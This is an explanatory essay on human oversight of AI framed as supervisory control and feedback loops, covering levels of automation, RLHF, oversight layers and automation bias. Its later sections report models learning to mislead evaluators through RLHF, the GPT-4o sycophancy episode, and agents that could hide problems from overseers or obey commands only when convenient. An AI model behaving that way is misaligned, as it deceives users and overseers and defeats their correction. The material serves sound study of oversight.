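# Human oversight of AI as supervisory control and as a feedback loop

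## Sheridan's supervisory control and the levels of automation

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms that people operated from a distance. Engineers later applied it to aircraft, power plants and industrial robots, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. A programmer who gives an AI system a task, watches it run commands and stops it when it goes wrong has much the same job as the operator of a remote arm. The analogy is looser for people who compare a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

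### The parts of a feedback loop

The theory starts from the feedback loop, a cycle in which a device or a person measures a system's behaviour, compares it with a goal and corrects it. In central heating, the goal is the temperature the householder sets on the thermostat, such as 20 °C. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the air, and the thermostat (the controller) switches on the boiler (the actuator) when the reading is below the goal. The room and its air are the plant, the control engineer's word for whatever the loop controls. The warmer air changes the reading, and the cycle starts again. The loop corrects for an open window because the thermometer registers the drop in temperature, even though nothing detects the window itself. A heater on a timer, by contrast, runs "open loop", coming on for an hour every morning however warm the room already is.

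A person can fill any of these roles. Someone who feels cold and puts more coal on the fire is sensor, controller and actuator at once. With a thermostat, the same person only sets a temperature and notices, perhaps after a day, if the house is unusually cold. The person is still part of a slow loop, while the fast loop runs inside the machine. Sheridan and Ferrell arrived at this division of labour because they wanted to control a robotic arm on the moon from Earth.

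### Moving and waiting

By the late 1940s, operators could handle radioactive material in sealed cells through mechanical linkages that copied their hand movements, and they saw the result of each movement at once. Over long distances, they would see it only after a delay. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a thesis that Sheridan supervised, put the round trip for a signal between the earth and the moon, by relay satellite, at five to six seconds.

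Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, reported an early experiment on the problem. Operators had to grasp a small block with a simple manipulator that moved in two directions and could grip, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Delay can make a loop unstable, so an operator may overshoot, correct too late and overshoot again. Most operators avoided this without instruction. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that they made a movement open loop, stopped, waited to see what it had done, and only then made the next one. They used this "move and wait" strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from data he had collected without one.

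If one leaves out a small allowance for reaction time, the relation is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the delay. Suppose that stacking two blocks takes 6 seconds without delay and that the operator stops to look 8 times. With a delay of 3.5 seconds the task takes 6 + 8 × 3.5 = 34 seconds, and the operator spends 28 of them waiting. Precision makes matters worse. Ferrell found that the number of waits grew in a straight line with an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the distance to be covered divided by the tolerance at the end. Each halving of the tolerance therefore adds about the same number of waits.

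Ferrell's manipulator was rudimentary, and Black tested whether the result held for a conventional arm with six degrees of freedom. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg, while a pair of video recorders delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits in all three tasks, each at two levels of precision, though the sample was small. The delay affected the final positioning most, where the subjects needed the most precision, and it made completion times more variable.

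An engineer can reduce two numbers in the formula, d and N. The speed of light sets a minimum for d, so reducing N is more promising. If the operator in the example had to stop and look only twice, the task would take 13 seconds instead of 34, but something else would have to make the small corrections in between.

### The computer at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote site that could make limited decisions under the supervision of a distant person. The person sends a command such as "grasp the block", the computer makes the corrections using sensors on the arm, and the person looks at the result. The person therefore waits through the delay once per command instead of once per correction.

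In a later review, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, Sheridan recalled that supervisory control also helped when there was no communication delay, because a mechanical arm sometimes has to react faster than its operator can to avoid hitting something or dropping what it holds. He added that the subordinate machine does not have to be remote.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), written for the US National Research Council, gives a strict and a looser definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, and the computer "itself closes a control loop" through its own sensors and effectors. In the looser sense, the computer works out detailed actions from the operator's commands without immediate feedback to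 the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy also held that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, since the person must remain able to set new subgoals.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the arrangement as two loops, an outer one through the person and the computer and an inner one through the computer and the controlled process. The supervisor's work in the outer loop comes down to five functions:

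- **Plan:** decide what the machine should achieve and within what limits, for instance which rock a lunar arm should collect.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into commands that the computer can execute.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic execution and notice when it fails or finishes.
- **Intervene:** take over by hand in an emergency, or reprogram the machine.
- **Learn:** draw on accumulated experience for the next plan.

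Sheridan's 1984 list has six functions instead of five because he counted discovering a failure separately from monitoring. In both lists, monitoring is a small part of the supervisor's job. An organisation that only tells someone to watch a system on a screen has assigned one of the five functions, and perhaps part of a second if there is a stop button.

### Ten levels, four stages

None of this settles how much to hand over to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles and their manipulators, offered a scale of ten levels of automation. Most later writers use the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it, which runs in paraphrase as follows:

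1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
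9. The computer acts and reports only if it selects the event as worth reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, without regard to the person.

The levels describe different kinds of things. Levels 1 to 4 concern advice, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern only what the person finds out afterwards. There is no reason to think the distance from 2 to 3 equals the distance from 5 to 6, so the numbers are best treated as labels in a rough order.

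A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages that loosely follow how people process information: gathering data (information acquisition), drawing inferences from them (information analysis), choosing what to do (decision selection), and doing it (action implementation). Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can automate data gathering almost completely and leave the choice to a person.

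To choose the levels, a designer first considers how each level would affect the person's performance, because automation changes human work and does not simply remove some of it. The primary criteria include mental workload and awareness of the situation, along with complacency and loss of skill, which are known harms of high automation. The designer then applies secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the design fails either set of criteria, the designer chooses different levels.

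Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer) reads a project's files freely but asks the developer's permission before running any command. The developer then changes one setting, and the agent now shows each command for ten seconds, then runs it unless the developer objects.

| Stage | What the agent does | Asks permission | Acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
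| Information acquisition | Opens files, reads error logs | High | High |
| Information analysis | Infers the likely cause of a fault | High | High |
| Decision selection | Picks the next command | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Action implementation | Runs the command | High, after approval | High |

Three rows stay the same, and the fourth moves by one step. Under the primary criteria, this change has a benefit and a drawback, because fewer interruptions lighten the developer's workload, but the developer now has to notice a bad command in time. Under the secondary criteria, different commands may warrant different levels. Listing a folder's contents can do almost no harm and could run at level 7, while deleting a database should probably stay at level 5 even if the agent is nearly always right.

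### In the loop and on the loop

One step on the scale can be a large change. If the developer goes to make coffee, an agent at level 5 stops at its next command and waits for the developer to return, while an agent at level 6 carries on. Level 5 is usually called "in the loop", meaning that nothing happens until the person acts, and level 6 is called "on the loop", meaning that the system proceeds unless the person steps in.

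Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two terms causally. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They place the change from one role to the other between levels 5 and 6, and object that the scale treats it as one more increment. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the scale, since anyone who knows where the change falls can still use the numbers.

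Baum and Laux also sort on-the-loop control by its timing. Control is synchronous if the person can step in before a decision takes effect, as in the ten-second veto. In asynchronous control, the person reviews logs later and can change only how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory control, the person sets limits beforehand and revises them based on what happens, as when a developer keeps a list of commands the agent may run. One person often holds several of these positions at once. In their example of an automated car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), may override the choice of route (on the loop), and cannot interrupt emergency braking, though someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance.

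In-the-loop control is not necessarily safer than on-the-loop control. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) apply the same taxonomy and point out that routine approval provides no oversight. If a developer presses "yes" four hundred times a day, the system's actions still depend on the developer's approval, but the developer isn't overseeing them. Baum and Laux regard the oversight that laws require as a form of on-the-loop control, which needs a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, as well as being in the right position.

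The field study by Faas and colleagues shows that people can have a place in the loop but little ability to change the system. Over three months, eight university tutors each reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and a group of 159 students, and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Mostly it did not, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality first and the team used it only once to update the assistant. In the heating example's terms, the loop had a sensor and a controller, but its actuator worked only once in the semester. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this is, but anyone who sets up a review of AI logs could check whether the feedback is used.

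### The dispute over levels

The scale has long had critics, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, thinks the scale did harm because it puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, which implies that a designer who wants more of one must give up some of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) admits that his own textbook repeated this picture, and he replaces the line with two axes, one for human control and one for automation. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because there is no time to consult anybody. Playing the piano is the reverse. He argues that most complex work belongs where both are high, and his example is the surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions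 than an unaided hand could.

The coding agent example partly supports his claim. Suppose two agents both operate at level 6. One shows only the command for ten seconds. The other also shows which files the command will change and provides a button to undo the change afterwards. The developer has more control over the second agent, although the level of automation is the same. But the level of automation can still affect control. Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes some control away from the developer, and an undo button can't recall a message the agent has already sent to a customer.

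Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study joint work between people and machines, object that levels divide a task between two parties but leave out how each depends on the other during the work. For example, the agent may need to learn from the developer which database is live, and the developer may need to see early on which approach the agent has taken. The researchers want designers to start with these dependencies and ask what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Shneiderman, another critic of the levels, rejects the idea of the computer as a teammate, which he finds in Johnson's work. He wants people to think of themselves as operating a device.

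David Kaber, a North Carolina State University engineer who had worked within the tradition, started the fullest exchange, in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's summary, he took up the conceptual criticisms that designers should not use some of the levels at all, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. He also doubted that models built on human information processing describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of this. They thought the whole approach was nearing a crisis and wanted research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

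EE World quotes Sheridan's reply to Kaber, in which he conceded that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. This lowers what people should expect of the levels. On this view, they are a vocabulary for describing designs, which can be useful even if it doesn't determine which design to choose.

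Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the 2000 model, conceded less. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some places and elaborated it in others. He defended the claim that a higher degree of automation, a measure that combines stage and level, tends to improve performance when the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Experiments can test this claim, and it does not depend on the ten levels.

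## How AI oversight and RLHF work as feedback loops

A feedback loop describes how a person sees a result, corrects it and finds out whether the correction helped. The levels of automation leave out this sequence because they describe how a person and a machine share work at one moment. People correct AI systems through two feedback loops. In the run-time loop, a person such as a doctor or a developer checks what a system does while it is in use and steps in. The training loop comes earlier, when a company uses people's judgements to change how a model answers in general.

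### The run-time loop

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) model oversight as a cybernetic loop, in which the overseer keeps adjusting a system based on the effects of earlier adjustments. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risks against the goals of oversight, and decides whether and how to intervene. Any intervention changes what the overseer sees next.

Their worked example is a hospital tool that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Suppose it gives a low probability for a scan in which the radiologist can see a small bleed. The radiologist notices the miss, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report.

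That correction helps one patient but doesn't change the tool, so a similar scan next week will probably get the same low score. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers, each with its own version of the loop. The radiologist works in the real-time layer, on single outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together. A clinical safety officer might see on a dashboard that misses are accumulating in one group of patients, and a governance committee might then limit the tool to other groups, or a clinical lead might suspend it and report the fault to the vendor. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the vendor retrain the model. Information also has to pass between the layers. If nobody records the radiologist's correction, the safety officer's dashboard won't show it.

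For the loop to work, the relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take. For example, even a skilled radiologist who reads only the scans a tool flags will never see the cases it missed. Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template is usable, but they did not measure whether oversight designed this way prevents more harm.

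Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would not call all of this oversight. They reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy and governance or for review after the fact, which serve to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. On their definitions, the radiologist who corrects a report before it goes out exercises control, while the safety officer who studies last month's errors exercises oversight. The distinction matters in practice because oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control. An officer who finds a pattern of misses but cannot restrict the tool can only document it. Manheim and Homewood admit that the boundary between control and oversight depends on how one defines the system. A quality inspector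 at the end of a production line is part of the line's control if the system includes the inspector, and a separate overseer if it does not.

Manheim and Homewood classify RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as control exercised in advance, because it shapes a model's behavior before anyone uses the model.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developer has trained it to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard three-step procedure.

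The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices.

**Reward model.** The developer trains another model to give each answer a score, r, such that the scores predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the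 scores to reduce the total penalty.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that giving each answer a single score restricts RLHF to transitive preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences.

**Optimisation.** The language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, now answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

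expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and it is zero if they have not changed. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small β lets it move further to increase reward.

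### Where the goal comes from

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of control theory to RLHF. It describes reinforcement learning as the controller, the language model as the system it regulates, and people's feedback as the source of the signal. The table lists the other parts alongside the heating example and the CT tool.

| Part | Central heating | CT tool in use | RLHF |
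|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room and its air | The tool and the diagnoses that rely on it | The language model |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Radiologist's reading of the scan, dashboards | People's comparisons, then the reward model in their place |
| Controller | Thermostat | Radiologist, governance committee | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Actuator | Boiler | Changing a report, suspending the tool | Changes to the model's weights |
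| Goal | 20 °C on the dial | Few missed bleeds, little needless treatment | Inferred from the comparisons |

The last row shows the main difference. Lambert also uses a thermostat to explain reinforcement learning, but there the designer writes the target into the reward, which gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 °F. Nobody can write such a rule for a good answer to a question about grief or tax law. In RLHF, the reward model learns what counts as good from people's choices, so the sensor's readings also supply the goal. A thermostat's target stays at 20 °C even if its thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a second thermometer will expose the fault. But if raters consistently overrate confident answers, the reward model will treat confidence as part of the goal, and nothing inside the loop will show the error.

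Developers also state goals in instructions for raters and in documents such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But these documents affect RLHF only as far as they change the ratings. For some tasks, developers can replace ratings with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert describes this as a separate stage of training now used alongside RLHF.

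The loop is also open for much of the time. During optimisation, the reward model scores the answers, and no person needs to look at them. The policy may begin to write in ways that no rater compared, and the reward model will score those answers by extrapolation. People can correct the scores only when the developer collects new comparisons. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and according to Lambert, the leading models were going through many rounds of training by 2026. More rounds shorten the periods without correction, provided that people can recognise what has gone wrong.

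### What optimisation does to errors of judgement

Suppose a model can answer a question frankly or flatteringly, and at first does each half the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, so a well-fitted reward model scores it one point higher. The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 73% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 99% of the time. In the second case, the algorithm has worked as intended, but it has turned the raters' moderate preference into almost uniform behaviour, amplifying a mistake if that preference was wrong.

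In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach models to exploit such mistakes. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used a general reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site, and a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programs, they found that people checking code typically write two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

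People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Wen and colleagues compared these judgments with the known correct answers.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
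|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

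The results are for models with seven billion parameters, under tight time limits, and the reward for programs was deliberately shallow, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. The mechanism is still a problem for the thermostat analogy, because the training made the human sensor less accurate, which a boiler doesn't do to a thermometer.

A related failure reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal,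 which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response and launched the update. The testers were a more independent sensor than the user trial, which relied partly on thumbs ratings. The update had begun to optimise much the same signal, so the trial was poorly suited to showing that the signal was misleading.

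By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The run-time loop thus corrected, within five days, an error that the training loop had helped produce. OpenAI didn't report how much each change in the update contributed to the error, so the effect of the thumbs ratings can't be isolated. The company has since said it will evaluate models for sycophancy before launch and block a launch over concerns about behaviour even if user tests look good.

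### When approvals become training data

Users of AI agents give another kind of feedback when they approve a plan or a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this could connect the run-time loop to the training loop in a harmful way. An alert developer reads an agent's plan and sometimes refuses it, while a tired one approves anything that sounds fluent. If the company counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent will learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans simplified for skimming. Those outputs make careful checking less likely, so the next batch of approvals is even less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the company measures approval when it wants correct actions that someone has properly examined.

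Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the effect has not been measured, but parts of it have support. In the GPT-4o episode, a company trained on users' reactions, and Wen and colleagues showed that optimising for weak checks can produce errors that are harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues also cite later research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more, and gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs or actions had become less aligned with reality. To measure the whole loop, researchers would have to follow an agent through several rounds of training on approvals and check whether this made the approvals less careful.

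One objection is that users can give low ratings to outputs that undermine their judgement. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes people prefer outputs that help them oversee the AI well, which research on sycophancy gives reason to doubt. They would use approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure. For instance, a company could plant known errors in an agent's output and discount approvals from sessions in which the user missed them. This would give the loop a reference that doesn't come from the approvals themselves.

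### The case for and against control theory

So far the loop has been used to describe who does what, but Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Control engineers, by contrast, can often prove that a system will stay within certain limits. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware to society, so that researchers can specify where a given control acts and how it affects the others.

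A toy model illustrates the idea. Let w be the list of a model's weights, u the correction that training applies and y a measured safety score, for instance for toxicity:

w(next) = w − u + noise

y = c · w + noise

Here c is a known list of how much each weight contributes to the score. Given these equations and a formula for how bad errors are, control theory gives the best way to estimate the weights from the score and the best correction to make.

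A heating engineer knows that the boiler warms the room and roughly how fast. But toxicity in a real language model isn't a weighted sum of the parameters, so no developer can write down c, the list of how much each parameter contributes. Manheim and Homewood note that controllability, in control theory, requires a known system and sufficient feedback. Engineers can meet those conditions for a fuel injector pump. For a system whose context changes or whose range of actions is unrestricted, Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible, at least for now, to design controls that limit failures. Perrier accepts that AI systems are enormously complex, but replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, where even an approximate model can give useful bounds. This reply is fair for some parts of the stack, but robust control typically needs a limit on how wrong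 the model of the controlled system can be. It is unclear where that limit would come from when a language model faces a new kind of request.

Observation is a further difficulty. In the toy model, repeated readings of y can reveal only one weighted sum of the weights, and the rest could drift unseen. A developer can read every weight of its own model but can't easily tell whether those weights amount to a tendency to mislead. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small detector that works on a model's internal activity. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Perrier regards interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, as a partner of control theory that could supply better measurements. That may be right, but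 it means control theory can't provide its guarantees until those measurements are available.

The hardest objection is that the plant, here the AI system, may be able to model its overseer, whereas the air in a room can't learn where the thermometer is. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose plans or explanations that hide a problem. Perrier responds with game theory, which treats the overseer and the AI system as players who each respond to the other's strategy. He acknowledges that the equations can be very hard to solve. They also require the objectives of both players, and the overseer is unsure of the AI system's real objective.

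A less ambitious use of control loops avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need equations. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) draw on a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws the loop and asks how each control action could become unsafe. For example, a developer might fail to give a coding agent a stop command, give it when stopping would do harm (such as halfway through a database repair), give it too late or lift it too soon. The analyst then looks for causes in the controller, the sensor, the actuator, the plant and the delays between them.

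An AI system that works against its overseer is one more cause in this scheme. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the system has goals other than those its designer intended and obeys a command only when the command doesn't interfere with them. They classify this as a fault in the controller's process model, the overseer's picture of the system, because the overseer wrongly assumed that the goals were shared. This classification gives a safety team a reason to stop relying on the off switch alone, but it doesn't provide a way to find out what the system's goals are.

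Barrett and colleagues applied the method only to a simple arrangement, with human controllers and an AI system inside the process those people control. They excluded self-modifying systems and groups of interacting agents. They did not compare the method with other ways of finding hazards, and they leave open whether it can be applied to AI much more capable than people. If such a system turned out to be uncontrollable, drawing a control loop would not change that, but they argue that the attempt could show the designers that they have no effective control structure and should not build the system.

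## Automation bias and complacency in human overseers

A control loop with a person in it works only if the person notices when something has gone wrong. Decades of experiments show that people are bad at noticing errors when a machine is usually right, and recent results from coding agents and medicine are similar.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to sort an overseer's decisions into four outcomes. When a developer reviews an AI's commands, stopping a dangerous command is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Stopping a harmless command is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection.

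A miss can have two causes. The developer may be unable to tell the dangerous command from a harmless one, which is a lack of sensitivity. Or the developer may have a suspicion but want stronger evidence before interrupting the agent, which means a high threshold. Psychologists estimate sensitivity from two rates together:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a developer stops 80% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If the same developer becomes more reluctant to interrupt and stops only 0.1% of harmless commands, the developer also stops only about 27% of dangerous ones, even though their ability to tell the two apart has not changed.

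Rare failures push the threshold up. The threshold that keeps expected costs lowest is

(harmless commands ÷ dangerous commands) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the command is dangerous than if it is harmless before the developer should stop it. Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a needless interruption. If one command in ten is dangerous, the threshold is 1, and the developer should stop any command when the evidence is more likely under danger than under harmlessness. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to 111. Even a perfectly rational overseer will therefore miss a larger share of failures as they become rarer, unless the harm from each miss rises enough to offset this.

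### Two errors and two tendencies

Researchers also classify an overseer's errors by what the machine did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a radiologist may overlook a small bleed that a CT tool fails to flag. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, such as when the tool marks a harmless shadow as a bleed and the radiologist reports one.

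Automation bias includes both omission errors, where a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Complacency means paying less attention to checking a machine that has usually been right. It often leads to omission errors, but a radiologist can also study a scan carefully and still trust the tool over the evidence, which is automation bias without much complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats the two as overlapping and gives attention a central role in both.

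### The classic experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with malfunctions on a set of gauges. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than the others did. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well whatever the reliability, so the lapse depended on having other work to do.

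*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught either 14 or 9. Among the 24 participants, those with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Surprisingly, detection within the constant group did not differ significantly between people who had to catch seven malfunctions in every block and those who had to catch two.

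The researchers had expected constancy to matter because people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, then stop revising it. But each subgroup had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. Participants were also told to focus on steering and fuel, so some of what the researchers called complacency may have been a sensible division of attention.

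In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

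| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instructions |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

The omission errors came from having the aid, since students without it missed almost none of the same events. On average, students with the aid guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not make these errors because they thought it was infallible. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. The aid still improved performance overall, so removing it would have led to more ordinary errors.

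A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation helps when it works and hurts when it fails, a claim Wickens later defended. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over manually (−0.34). In six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing an action, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. This comparison is the main evidence for leaving some of the choice of action to a person. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured the takeover, so the −0.90 is less reliable than its size suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such data can be used to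 predict performance in a complex system.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better machines can make the overseer's job harder. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including handling unusual faults. The operator's contribution may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced.

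Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to make this contribution. Manual skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom apply. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

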